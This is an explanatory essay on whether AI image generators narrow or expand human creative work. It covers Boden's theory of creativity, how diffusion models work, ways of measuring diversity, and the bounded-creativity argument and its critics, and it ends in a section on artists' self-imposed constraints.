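# Whether AI image generators narrow or expand human creative work: the bounded-creativity argument and its critics

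## What is a space of creative work, and what does an image generator do?

AI image generators are programs that make pictures from instructions, usually a written description called a prompt. Enthusiasts began using them in 2021, and they are now a mass product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with that company's models alone.

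Artists, critics and researchers disagree about how image generators affect human art. On one side, defenders of the bounded-creativity argument say that painters and designers can make only what their techniques, knowledge and surroundings allow, so a machine that makes images could extend what people produce instead of replacing it. Several authors hold parts of this argument, but it has no known founding text. Critics answer that generators stay close to their training images, pull work towards a common style and weaken the human practice they depend on. Both sides talk about art as if it were a territory that people have only partly explored.

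### The creative space and the reachable set

A creative space is the set of works that people could make in a domain such as painting, arranged so that similar works lie close together. Two Dutch flower paintings from the 1650s would be close to each other and far from a colour field painting by Mark Rothko. Velardo and Vallati (2016) formalised this idea in *A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents*, representing every possible artefact, from a sculpture to a scientific theory, as a distinct point in a space of many dimensions.

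The space of digital pictures of a fixed size is finite. Mika Hämäläinen, writing on the blog of Metropolia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, considers images of 512 by 512 pixels in which each pixel has one of a fixed list of colours. With 256 colours, there are 256 to the power 262,144 possible images, a number with more than 631,000 digits. They include every photograph anyone will ever take of a painting at that size and in those colours. Almost all the others look like television static, so a list of pixels is a poor way to map art. Shifting a detailed portrait two pixels to the left also changes most of the numbers in the list, though no viewer would notice. Researchers therefore map pictures using an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes for each picture, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists.

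No painter can reach the whole space. The reachable set is the part that a given person or society can reach with its techniques, knowledge and surroundings. Velardo and Vallati call their version the "potential generation space" and define it as everything an agent would produce if it continued forever with its constraints unchanged. Internal constraints, such as a human painter's inability to make a painting a micron across, hold for the agent's whole life. External constraints come from culture and training, and they can change. Their example is a musician who has grown up with only African music and cannot write anything like Western classical music until she starts to listen to it or study it. A painter who has seen icons all her life and never a picture in linear perspective is in much the same position.

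Internal constraints always keep the reachable set smaller than the creative space. The set's border can still move, because tools, teaching and exposure to other people's work all act on the external constraints. The dispute over generators is largely about that border.

Velardo and Vallati define the space a whole society can reach as the union of the spaces of all agents that share the same internal constraints, under every possible set of external constraints. For human beings, this union includes the art of cultures that never existed, so it is an upper limit for the species. Living artists, with the training and materials they have now, could together reach a far smaller space, which is usually what people have in mind when they ask what humanity can make.

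### Boden's distinctions

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden used the metaphor of a space to classify creative acts. She defined a creative person as someone who produces ideas or objects that are new, surprising, and valuable. She then analyzed what "new" and "surprising" mean.

An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is valuable, surprising and new to the person who has it. It is H-creative (for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Suppose a student works out for herself that shadows on snow can look blue, and paints them that way. Her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, since Monet was painting bluish shadows on snow in the 1860s. Boden does not think less of a person in the student's position, because someone who wants to know how minds produce ideas is interested in how the student reached hers, even if others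 had it before.

Boden's three kinds of creativity correspond to three kinds of surprise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and collage is her example from art. Magritte's painting of a locomotive steaming out of a fireplace also does this. Boden adds that the ideas must be connected in some intelligible way, as the locomotive and fireplace are by smoke and fire. A random pair of objects would be just as improbable but much less interesting.

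Exploratory creativity produces new work within an existing style. Boden gives the example of the portraitists who draw tourists in London's Leicester Square. They draw new faces every day, and occasionally one of them finds that the style can capture the set of a head better than before. The style already allowed this, but the artist had not tried it.

Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so people can have ideas that were unthinkable under the old rules. Boden compares this to re-routing the motorway and names Picasso as an example. When Picasso and Braque developed Cubism, they dropped the rule that a picture shows its subject from a single viewpoint. Any painter could then make pictures that would previously have counted as mistakes.

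The distinction between exploring and transforming is less clear than it seems. In a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), a shorter version of Boden's essay, the computer scientist Alan Bundy argued that above every space of works is a space of rules for making them, so changing the rules is exploring that higher space. His example was rugby, whose governing body keeps changing the laws to make the game safer or livelier. Bundy acknowledged that transformation sometimes requires building the higher space first, which is harder than exploring it, and said that with computers a human programmer has always done this already. If he is right, calling a picture "transformational" means little unless we say which rules it changed.

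### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON, one of Boden's examples of a machine that explores, followed rules that Cohen wrote. Current generators extract their rules from existing pictures, the training data. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) defines a generative model by assuming that an unknown probability distribution produced a large collection of pictures. Under that distribution, a plausible landscape is likely and a screen of static is very unlikely. The model has its own distribution that mimics the unknown one, so each sample looks as if it belonged to the collection. One failure that matters for art is mode collapse, in which the model produces a few typical pictures even though the collection held many kinds.

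In 2021, text became the usual way to steer such models. Oppenlaender (2022), in *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation*, traces the change to CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP had learned to match descriptions with pictures by training on a large body of images and text from the web. Within months enthusiasts had connected it to existing image models, and Ryan Murdoch's "Big Sleep" and Katherine Crowson's VQGAN-CLIP started a small art movement online. By 2022 diffusion models had displaced these systems.

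A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, a program takes a captioned picture and mixes it with random noise, anywhere from a faint grain to pure static. If x₀ is the picture, ε the noise, and a number a runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing but noise), the mixture is

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

A neural network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to make the squared error slightly smaller. It repeats this for many millions of pictures. A network that can separate the noise from a half-ruined photograph of a horse has to contain a good deal of information about how horses look.

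To make a new picture, the program runs the repair on pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and gives the slightly cleaner result back to the network. After a few dozen rounds, the result is an image. The early rounds set the layout and large shapes, and the later ones fill in edges and texture. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which saves a lot of computing.

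A text network, which may be CLIP's own, converts a prompt such as "a red barn in snow" into numbers called an embedding. The repairing network receives this embedding at every round, which shifts its estimate towards the noise that would be hiding a picture of a red barn in snow.

On its own this steering is rather weak, so developers exaggerate it. At each round the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the program combines them:

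estimate used = (without prompt) + w × [(with prompt) − (without prompt)]

The number w is the guidance setting. At w = 1 the prompt has its ordinary influence. Users of open models such as Stable Diffusion have often set it to around 7. High guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better and resemble one another more, because guidance roughly multiplies the chance of each picture by its fit to the prompt raised to the power w. If two kinds of picture are equally common overall and one fits the prompt 1.5 times as well as the other, they turn up in a ratio of 3 to 2 at w = 1. At w = 7.5 the ratio is 1.5 to the power 7.5, or about 21 to 1, and the kind that fits less well drops from 40% of the results to under 5%. Turning the setting down restores the variety but also produces more pictures that miss the point of the prompt.

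Customers also don't quite want faithful imitation of the training data, since much of it is dull, so developers tune their models on human preferences. People choose the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, and developers train a scoring model to predict these choices. They then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher, which also tends to reduce variety.

Boden described older "evolutionary" art programs that altered their own rules at random and bred new images from the best of each generation. A person had to pick the best ones, because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for a machine to apply them. Preference tuning avoids this problem by copying the pattern in a large number of choices. But the values it copies are those of the people who made the choices, and as Boden wrote for the National Humanities Center, aesthetic values vary across cultures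 and change over time.

Other generators build a picture as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the pieces before it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms (public internet material, data from partners, and contributions from users and trainers) and does not disclose which method the generator uses. Franceschelli and Musolesi's term "generative model" covers both designs.

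### Controls beyond the prompt

A prompt gives only rough control to someone with a particular picture in mind, and artists who use generators seriously also rely on other controls.

In image-to-image generation, the program partly covers an existing picture with noise, then removes the noise to make a new picture. A little noise changes the surfaces but keeps the composition, while a lot keeps only the rough arrangement of light and colour. Pose and depth control use an additional network that takes in a stick figure, or a map of how far each part of the scene is from the viewer, so the artist decides where the bodies and walls go and the model renders them. Inpainting regenerates only a marked region of the picture.

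Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The artist or developer continues training it on a small set of images, such as a few dozen of one painter's works, and its pictures then tend to resemble that set whatever the prompt. Findings about the standard model may therefore not apply to artists who use a fine-tuned one.

Simple versions of these controls have reached the mass market. OpenAI's September 2026 release lets users guide the final image with a rough sketch and attach comments to the spot they want changed. Midjourney's V8.2 edit model accepts up to four reference images at once and edits pictures by plain-language instruction, according to gen-ai.news' *Edit Model for V8* (2026). Niji 8, an anime generator in the Midjourney family, can put the same character into new settings. niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026) demonstrates this with a green-haired girl moved onto a boat.

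Choosing among results is also a form of control. Oppenlaender got striking pictures from several early systems by typing in song lyrics, single letters and emojis. He concluded that an image is a poor guide to how creative its maker was. In his account, much of the human contribution lies in revising prompts and curating both single images and a whole portfolio.

No single image generator is best at everything in late 2026. *Meilleurs générateurs d'images par IA* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first on 30 October among the models that developers can call from their own software. The ranking uses Elo scores, which are based on how often people prefer a model's pictures in paired comparisons, and it does not properly cover Midjourney V8.2. Google's Nano Banana 2 is the closest rival in many comparisons. *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (Journal du Net,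 2026) describes four tests in which neither model won every time, though one cost about twice as much as the other. Ideogram, Adobe Firefly, FLUX.2 and Qwen Image 2 are also widely used.

At this level, quality no longer distinguishes image generators much. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which thirteen production professionals at the image company Everypixel found that the best choice depended on the job. GPT Image 2, the predecessor of OpenAI's current models, ranked above photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage over them in side-by-side comparisons.

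### Four meanings of "narrow" and "expand"

Whether such tools narrow or expand creative work depends on which quantity one has in mind, and there are at least four:

- Personal reach is the reachable set of one person. Someone who cannot draw, and can now produce a decent gouache of her own street, has gained a lot of it.
- Human reach is what people can make between them. The gouache adds nothing here, because any number of illustrators could have painted it.
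- Collective diversity is how far apart the works that people actually make lie from one another. A fall in it is homogenisation.
- The outer edge is how far out the most unusual works lie.

Personal reach, human reach and collective diversity can move in different directions. Suppose one painter works in styles A and B, another works in C and D, and a generator then lets both work in all four. Each painter's personal reach has doubled, but human reach hasn't changed. If both then switch to C because they think it sells best, collective diversity falls, although neither has lost any ability.

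Much of the argument about generators shifts from one of these quantities to another. *Art and the science of generative AI* (Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2023) gives two opposite forecasts. Generators could raise the diversity of art by bringing in more creators, or lower it, because models may favour the common over the rare and carry the biases of their training data. The hopeful forecast starts from a gain in personal reach and assumes that the newcomers will use it to make different things, which is a claim about behaviour that needs its own evidence.

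Nobody can measure reach directly, since it includes works that nobody has made. Researchers instead collect existing works, compute an embedding for each, and measure the resulting cloud of points, as in the studies of art platforms. They mostly use three measures.

Average pairwise distance is the distance between two works, averaged over every possible pair. It is the natural measure of collective diversity, and it reflects where most of the works lie.

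The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Its boundary is the idea frontier, and its area (or volume, in more dimensions) is one measure of the outer edge. Only the outermost works affect the hull, so a single extreme outlier can enlarge it considerably. Adding works can never shrink it, so the hull of a growing archive stays the same size or expands regardless of what artists do. A report that the frontier has grown is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of how much it would have grown anyway.

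Density-based novelty scores each work by how empty its neighbourhood is, for instance by its average distance to the three nearest other works. A painting that fills an untouched gap between two traditions scores high on this measure, even though it leaves the frontier of the hull unchanged.

All three depend on the embedding. Embeddings trained on captions are good at separating images by what people name in captions, which is mostly subject matter, and less good at separating them by how the paint is handled. A group of artists could diversify their brushwork while their works' positions in the embedding hardly change.

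A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Four works sit on a flat map at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The hull is the square, with an area of 4. Of the six pairs, four are 2 apart and two are 2.83 apart, so the average distance is 2.28. Suppose each work then moves slightly outward, to (±1.1, ±1.1), and sixteen identical works are added at the centre. The square grows to 2.2 by 2.2, but 120 of the 190 pairs now join two of the identical works, at a distance of zero.

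| Measure | Four works | Twenty works |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the convex hull | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| Average pairwise distance | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| Corner work's average distance to its three nearest neighbours | 2.28 | 1.56 |

One researcher could correctly report that the artists had expanded their territory by 21%, and another that their works had become almost four times as alike. By the density measure, the corner works count as less novel than before, even though they have moved outward, because the once-empty middle of the map has filled up.

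The average distance between the four original works rose to 2.50. The overall average fell only because of the sixteen newcomers, so a drop like this can occur without any established artist becoming more conventional.

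## How does the bounded-creativity argument go, and is it valid?

The version of the bounded-creativity argument below is a reconstruction from claims that art historians, artists, engineers and a think-tank president have made separately:

1. People make work from the techniques, knowledge and surroundings they have.
2. So they can reach only part of the creative space.
3. An image generator lets them reach works outside that part.
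4. People still choose and direct what the generator makes.

Therefore, image generators extend human creative work.

*AI Won't Replace Human Creativity. It Will Unleash It* (Lehrer, 2026) comes closest to making the whole case. Eli Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, begins with Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey where thousands of people lived between about 7500 and 5600 BCE. They painted murals and traded widely, but they had no streets, doors or clear marketplaces, and Lehrer finds it plausible that nobody had yet invented many of these things. He concludes that human creativity "has always been bounded by tools, institutions, and coordination". He argues that AI widens the range of outputs a person can explore, while people still select among them, set a direction and fit ideas to human purposes.

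### Where the limits come from

The idea that artists can make only certain works is much older than computers. The art historian Heinrich Wölfflin wrote in *The Principles of Art History* (1915) that "Not everything is possible at all times." He retold a story about painters who tried to copy the same landscape at Tivoli exactly, but produced pictures as different as their personalities. Wölfflin argued, however, that the landscapes look much alike to later viewers, because all of them are recognisably in the manner of the Nazarenes, a German movement of the early nineteenth century. He thought every artist inherits a set of "optical" possibilities and works within it.

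Todd Cronan, an art historian at Emory University, objects in *Wölfflin and the Promise of Anonymity* (caa.reviews) that Wölfflin never argued for his strongest claim, that people in the past saw through a "totally different" structure. Wölfflin told his readers to assume it. The bounded-creativity argument depends only on the milder idea that a period's habits make some pictures likely and others very unlikely.

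George Kubler, a Yale historian of ancient American art, gave a fuller account of how such limits work in *The Shape of Time* (1962). He treated artworks as linked solutions to a shared problem, with each solution building on earlier ones. An artist joins one of these sequences at a moment he does not choose, which Kubler called an "entrance", and someone who arrives too early or too late will achieve less. *The Shape of Time Reconsidered* (Kubler, 1982) adds that the full range of artistic careers can unfold only in big cities, where many sequences are active at once. The Polish art historian Jan Białostocki thought this made great artists into well-prepared people with lucky timing. Kubler denied being a determinist and pointed out that he had repeatedly described different styles existing side by side.

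In a review of the 2008 reissue, David Wood of the Concord Museum compares Kubler's picture with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "design space", a range of possible designs so large that nobody could explore all of it. Wood suggests that artists may leave regions of it empty because the technology to reach them doesn't exist, the craftsmen who knew how to make such works have died out, or the works would be redundant or uninteresting. A missing technology or a lost craft limits what living artists can reach, but painters could still make the uninteresting works if they wanted to.

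Kubler also held that artists never use up a line of work. The Brooklyn Rail's *Ad Reinhardt and The Shape of Time* (2014) quotes his remark that no formal sequence is ever closed "by the exhaustion of all its possibilities". If so, there are always pictures that people could make but haven't. A generator might therefore add many new pictures without producing any that people could not have made.

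The word "bounded" follows the economist Herbert Simon. His *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limited knowledge and capacity for computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 proposal, which adds the environment a creature lives in. Knowledge, capacity and environment correspond fairly well to the knowledge, techniques and surroundings of premise 1. But Simon was contrasting real people with an ideal chooser who has full information and always finds the best option. There is no agreed best picture, so calling an artist "bounded" means only that there are works she cannot reach, not that she falls short of an ideal.

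### What a generator supplies

Defenders of premise 3 have at least two different contributions in mind, one of which is technique. In O'Reilly's *Artificial Creativity?*, Mike Loukides writes that a work of art needs an idea and the skill to carry it out, and that systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E provide the skill. Loukides, who says he is not much of an artist, could use one to make a painting of a tarsier eating an anaconda.

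In *Soul and Intention*, the animator Nina Paley argues that artists and AI models draw on more or less the same pool of culture, but that a model can take in vastly more of it than any one artist and so can produce a much broader range of styles. She holds that the intention behind an AI picture comes from the person who writes the prompt.

These contributions act on different limits, and the authors who describe human limits do not all mean the same ones.

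| What limits the artist | Who describes it | What a generator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of hand | Loukides | Supplies most of it |
| Knowledge of other art | Paley | Draws on far more pictures than one person has seen |
| The habits of seeing of a period | Wölfflin | Unclear: the model learned from many periods, but people living now tune it and pick from its results |
| The moment of joining a tradition | Kubler | Unclear: the artist can borrow from any sequence but still lives in her own time |
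| Institutions and demand | Lehrer | Very little |

Lehrer's opening example belongs in the last row. A picture generator might have shown the people of Çatalhöyük what a market square looks like, but they would still have needed traders, rules and a reason to want one.

### The gap between premises 2 and 3

Let C be the whole creative space, H the works that people can reach without a generator, and G the works that a generator can produce. Premise 2 is that H is smaller than C, and premise 3 is that G contains some works outside H. If premise 3 is true, then H and G together are larger than H alone, so people who can use the generator can reach more works. The argument is valid to that extent.

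Premise 2 does not support premise 3. If people can reach only part of the space, some works are beyond their reach, but a generator may be unable to reach those works either. If G lies entirely inside H, adding it to H changes nothing, however small H is. So it does not follow from the limits of human creativity alone that AI will extend it.

Another reason to worry about that step is that image generators learned from pictures people made. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (Chutaux, 2026) treats a collection of training data as a bounded world that shapes what a model can "represent, recombine, and invent". On that view, the generator has its own bounded reachable set.

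But a model that learned from pictures inside H isn't necessarily limited to making pictures inside H. A child who has learned to add from a few hundred worked sums can add numbers that appeared in none of them. Whether image models do anything comparable is a technical question, and neither human limits nor the source of the training data can settle it.

If the inhabitants of a village have each explored a few nearby valleys, and an editor compiles a guidebook entirely from their reports, any villager who reads it will learn of valleys she had never heard of. The village as a whole can also learn something new from the book, even though this seems impossible because villagers supplied everything in it. A reader might notice that one neighbour's path ends where another's begins, and so find a route over the mountains that nobody had walked.

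### The weak version

The conclusion is easy to defend for an individual, since even a generator that only imitated competent illustrators would take almost anyone beyond their own limits. This gives the weak version of the argument, that generators allow more people to realise their ideas. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), an experiment with professional artists and laypeople, mentions people who could not make a picture they had in mind because of physical limits as well as lack of skill. A painter who has lost the use of her hands gains a great deal from a generator even if it adds nothing to art as a whole.

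Lehrer's history mostly supports this version. He argues that people have seldom lacked ideas and have more often lacked the means to carry them out. The Romans understood the basic principles of steam power but had neither the materials nor the economic incentive to build useful engines. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines that nobody could build at the time. Someone patented a digital music player in 1979, decades before the device was practical.

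These examples come from engineering, but pictures are different. Nobody in Leonardo's time could have built his flying machine at any price. When someone today has an idea for a picture and cannot draw it, there is nearly always an illustrator who can. The generator makes that skill cheap and immediate, which matters a lot to people who could never have paid an illustrator, but it doesn't expand the range of pictures humans can make.

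### The strong version

The strong version is that generators lead to works nobody would otherwise have made. How hard this is to establish depends on whether it means that people could not have made the works without generators or only that they would not have.

The strong version fails if it is about what people can physically make. Someone with a list of colours could fill in one pixel every second and finish any picture of 512 by 512 pixels in about 73 hours, so people can make every digital image of that size. But they may be unable to think of the picture, or come across it, in the first place. Lehrer draws a similar line between ideas that may never have occurred to the people of Çatalhöyük and ideas that they could imagine but not realise. The weak version concerns ideas that people have but can't carry out, while the strong version concerns ideas that nobody has.

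Paley's point about breadth is the best reply to the worry that a generator cannot leave H. No individual has seen as many images as a large model is trained on. Kevin Kelly estimates in *Training AIs to Make Art*, published on The Technium, that a professional artist today will have viewed hundreds of thousands of images in a lifetime. The developers of Stable Diffusion drew on a public collection of more than five billion.

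Rough arithmetic shows that this difference matters little when a picture combines two familiar things, but potentially a great deal when it combines many. Suppose that picture-making draws on 1,000 traditions and techniques, and that each painter knows 20 of them. One painter can then try 190 of the 499,500 possible pairs, so a few thousand painters with well-spread training could cover every pair. There are about 8.25 trillion possible combinations of five, of which each painter can try 15,504, so covering them all would take at least 532 million painters. A model that had learned all 1,000 traditions and techniques could in principle attempt any of these combinations.

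The arithmetic overstates the machine's advantage in two ways. First, painters can go beyond what they already know by looking things up, traveling, and working with people who know things they don't. Second, almost all of the 8.25 trillion combinations would be worthless. Most fail Boden's condition that the combined ideas must connect in some intelligible way, and the arithmetic doesn't show how to find the ones that meet it.

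*Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) describes a deliberate attempt to build for the strong version. A small model chooses combinations of ideas for an automated art-making agent, favoring those that are coherent but culturally unusual. The model outperformed large general-purpose language models at this narrow task. The researchers hope to develop a collaborative version that would help artists find "culturally unconstrained ideas they might not otherwise imagine". That goal is almost exactly the strong version, but it is left for later work, and the experiments tested the system as a guide for the automated agent.

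Loukides proposes a harder test, in which someone arrives in the early twentieth century with a generator trained only on art up to 1900 and tries to get it to produce a Picasso or a Dalí. Loukides admits to having no idea how to ask for one. A user who had never seen Cubism wouldn't know what to type and might not recognise a Cubist picture as a success, so the test applies to the person as well as the model. Loukides also bets that an AI trained on the music that formed Beethoven would compose something that sounds a lot like Mozart and Haydn.

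The breadth of generators' training data is a good reason to believe that they help people find combinations nobody would have tried. It is a much weaker reason to believe that they lead to art as far from their training data as Cubism was from the painting of 1900, because even a wider collection contains only art that already exists.

### Do artists only recombine?

Paley defends generators by arguing that all creative work is derivative and that artists who think theirs is original misunderstand what they do. John Baldessari joked about a similar idea in *Painting for Kubler* (1966–68), a canvas of plain lettering that begins "This painting owes its existence to prior paintings." If Paley is right, the complaint that a generator only rearranges other people's art applies equally to painters.

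"Recombine" can mean two things here. In the broad sense, an artist makes work out of anything she has experienced, including other pictures, weather, illness and arguments. This is hard to deny, but it barely limits what she can make. In the narrow sense, she rearranges the parts and styles of earlier artworks. That can't be true of all art, because someone must have drawn the first animal without having seen a drawing of one. Later artists can also work from observation, as Monet did when he painted snow, even though he had many earlier paintings to learn from.

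Kubler's views sometimes complicate the arguments of both sides. He wrote that everything made now is a replica or variant of something a little older, which sounds like Paley. But he also believed in "prime objects", inventions that start a new line of work. The term is an analogy with prime numbers, which have no smaller factors except 1. Glenn Adamson, in Untapped's *The Radical Potential of “Prime Objects”* (2023), quotes Kubler's statement that their character "is not explained by their antecedents". Adamson adds that Kubler did not credit them to genius, or even to intention, and compared them to genetic mutations. Kubler conceded in 1982 that nobody can point to a prime object in its original state. He likened prime objects to the particles of nuclear physics, which physicists know only from the disturbances they cause.

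Critics think premise 1 makes human and machine learning look more alike than they are, because "knowledge and surroundings" covers very different things in the two cases. Cameron Shackell of Queensland University of Technology argues that human creativity comes from an "evolutionary clash of mind and world", while AI models rely on a statistical abstraction of digital data. He calls the models' creativity "generic" and thinks it is less likely to produce a eureka moment. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) found that image models remained well behind people at producing creative images. It offers a related explanation, that the models may be less sensitive to the complexity of the real world, but this is a conjecture. The models it tested are also now old.

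Chutaux's formula for creativity shows how easily one description can be made to fit both. She writes it as

C = αW + βP + γZ + ε

where W is an individual's worldview, P the patterns learned so far, Z the spirit of the age, and ε an accident that nobody planned. The Greek letters in front of the first three terms are weights. P grows with time, and time can be either a person's age or a number of training steps. Chutaux offers the formula as a scaffold for building systems and not as a way to score anyone, so it doesn't imply that a painter and a program are equally creative. Still, W contains a term for experience. In a painter's case that includes having been cold, in love or short of money. An image model has only the traces that such things leave in pictures and text.

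The same problem affects *Cultural Alien Sampler*, which lists among its limits the assumption that an artist's earlier work fully captures her cultural background. Such a system would miss any childhood experiences that a painter had never painted.

Opponents of generators can also overstate the difference. Some artists call these programs "collage machines", as though they cut up stored pictures and pasted them together. Sobel, writing in a Harvard law journal, rejects the metaphor, partly because it assumes that one can separate "mechanical" from "intellectual" copying. He also holds that generators clearly do learn to reproduce something from their training data, and that the important question is what they learn to reproduce. Learning how light falls on a face, for example, is quite different from memorising a particular portrait.

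The claim that artists only recombine is odd support for the bounded-creativity argument. It helps answer the charge that generators copy, but the more closely human and machine creativity resemble each other, the less reason we have to expect a generator to produce anything people wouldn't. Its only advantages would then be breadth and speed. If people instead draw on a world that generators have access to only indirectly, the human reachable set is larger than premise 1 suggests, and it is harder for a generator to produce something outside it. In both cases, the strong version of the argument needs other support.

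### Choosing is bounded too

Premise 4 has some experimental support. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* found that image models did better when people guided them, and concluded that the models depended on human prompting. *Expertise elevates AI usage* compared fifty professional artists with a matched group of laypeople using the same text-to-image model. The artists got better results, so training they had acquired without the model still helped them use it. But the second study also gave the creative task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did well enough that the researchers warned readers not to conclude that AI is now more creative than people. In these experiments, human direction improves the results but is not strictly necessary to make a picture.

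In *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2*, Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher who also paints, describes what directing an image generator can be like in practice. He spent part of 2022 trying prompts on DALL-E 2, including one for an installation by the Japanese artist Yayoi Kusama. After trying several locations that didn't work well, he thought of placing it in the Mezquita, the mosque-cathedral of Córdoba. He sent the result to an architect friend from that city, and they began a series of images of buildings in the styles of different architects. Hertzmann had not planned any of this. He writes that one idea led to another until he was far from where he had started, and that much of making art this way is curating results.

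David Casacuberta and Ariel Guersenzvaig doubt that a prompt can convey what matters most. In *Disembodied creativity in generative AI*, they argue that an expert's skill is internalised and tied to the body, so she cannot put it into instructions. A potter, for example, knows how hard to press the clay but cannot say how hard. If a good part of art consists of such knowledge, a person who directs by prompt can use only the part she can put into words. Sketches, reference images and local edits reduce the problem because they let an artist show what she means, but they don't give her back the feel of the material.

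Premises 1 and 4 together raise a further difficulty. If people's knowledge and surroundings limit what they make, the same limits presumably apply to what they choose. If a Dutch merchant of 1650 were offered a thousand generated pictures, one of them very like a Rothko, he would probably throw that one away as a failure. A work outside the human reachable set joins human art only if somebody recognises it as worth keeping, so people gain only the part of the generator's possible output that they would pick out.

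Simon's limit on computation applies here as well. DALL-E 2 took less than a minute to make ten images, which comes to at least 4,800 in an eight-hour day. Someone who looked at each for five seconds would need six hours and forty minutes to see them all, and they would still be a tiny fraction of the 8.25 trillion possible combinations. Lehrer accepts that as the number of possible ideas grows, the central challenge becomes choosing well. The advantage of breadth therefore depends on something that steers people towards the few combinations worth seeing. An artist who relies on her own taste for this is again restricted by her own limits, while if she relies on a scoring model that developers trained on other people's preferences, the picture she sees first is likely to be one that many people already like.

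This doesn't refute premise 4, because people can recognise a good deal that they couldn't have produced, such as a painting they enjoy but would never have thought of. Taste also changes. Hertzmann moved from Kusama to Córdoba to architecture in small steps, each of which made sense to him given the one before, and a long chain of such steps may end somewhere that couldn't have been predicted from the start. The merchant of 1650 might come to like the Rothko if he saw enough pictures in between. Kubler's sequences developed in much the same way, except that each step could take a generation.

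### From reach to work

The claim that generators extend human creative work is usually about what people do make, so showing that they could make more does not settle it. People may also stop doing other things. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that H stays the same when G is added, but H depends on skills that someone has to practise and teach. If illustrators stop learning egg tempera because a generator can imitate its look, H loses the works that only a tempera painter would have arrived at, and the total could shrink even though G contains plenty that is new.

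*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) makes a related point about society as a whole. Models get their abilities from generations of shared human work, but improving them will not necessarily expand what people can do together. Someone may make a discovery in a private session with an AI and never share it, while the company behind the model can keep learning from millions of such sessions. By premise 1, surroundings are part of what lets people create, and a remarkable picture that one person sees and deletes never becomes part of anyone else's surroundings.

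## Do limits restrict creativity or make it possible?

Many artists have found limits helpful. In *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis*, the psychologist Catrinel Haught-Tromp (2016) quotes the painter Georges Braque: "Limited means beget new forms, invite creation, make the style." Igor Stravinsky held much the same view about music. Defenders of the bounded-creativity argument, by contrast, treat human limits as obstacles that a generator could remove. If Braque and Stravinsky are right, removing those limits could make artists' work worse even though it gives them more options.

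Russ White states the objection most bluntly in Mind Matters' *Creativity Takes Discipline. AI Offers an Easy, but Boring, Way Out*: "If there are no limits, there is no creativity." Generators have plenty of limits of their own, so this can't be an objection to generators as such. It matters more which limits help creativity and whether generators remove them.

### Why artists choose constraints

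The social theorist Jon Elster asked in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) why anyone would want fewer options. Homer's Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the book's first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster writes that people bind themselves to protect against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

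Artists also bind themselves because it helps the work. Murray Smith (2024), in *Artistic Freedom Realised*, quotes Elster's description of art as a two-step process, "choice of constraints followed by choice within constraints". What an artist discovers while working within the constraints may lead her to revise them. Smith's example is Peter Gabriel, who banned cymbals and hi-hat from his third solo album in 1980 and took up African drumming techniques. He kept experimenting with percussion on the fourth album and allowed cymbals again on the fifth.

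According to the review *Creativity Constraints*, Elster divided constraints into those that come with the material, those that other people impose, and those that artists impose on themselves. The same limit can change category. Hasegawa (2022), in *Creating with Constraints*, repeats Elster's example of black-and-white film, which early cinematographers had to use and later ones could choose.

Smith thinks artists do best in a "sweet zone" between too many options and too few. He considers Stravinsky's claim that more constraints always bring more freedom a useful exaggeration. On Smith's view, whether a generator helps depends partly on how many options the artist already has. Someone with almost no means of making pictures may gain from more options, while an illustrator with a full studio may already have too many.

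### Ruling out the familiar solution

In *Crossing Disciplines*, Patricia Stokes, a Barnard College psychologist who had studied painting and worked in advertising, describes useful constraints as pairs. One constraint rules out part of a familiar solution, and the other points to a substitute. Someone painting by numbers doesn't have to search for a solution because the kit specifies every step, but an artist who blocks some of the usual steps has to look for others.

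Claude Monet is one of Stokes's main cases. In *Does Creativity Require Constraints*, a review of her book on the subject, Scott Barry Kaufman (2011) explains that Stokes believes Monet learned to vary his work in childhood and early training, then kept it varied by constantly setting himself new constraints. His paintings of Rouen Cathedral fit this description. He painted the same façade about thirty times from nearly the same place, so he had to find variety in light and colour.

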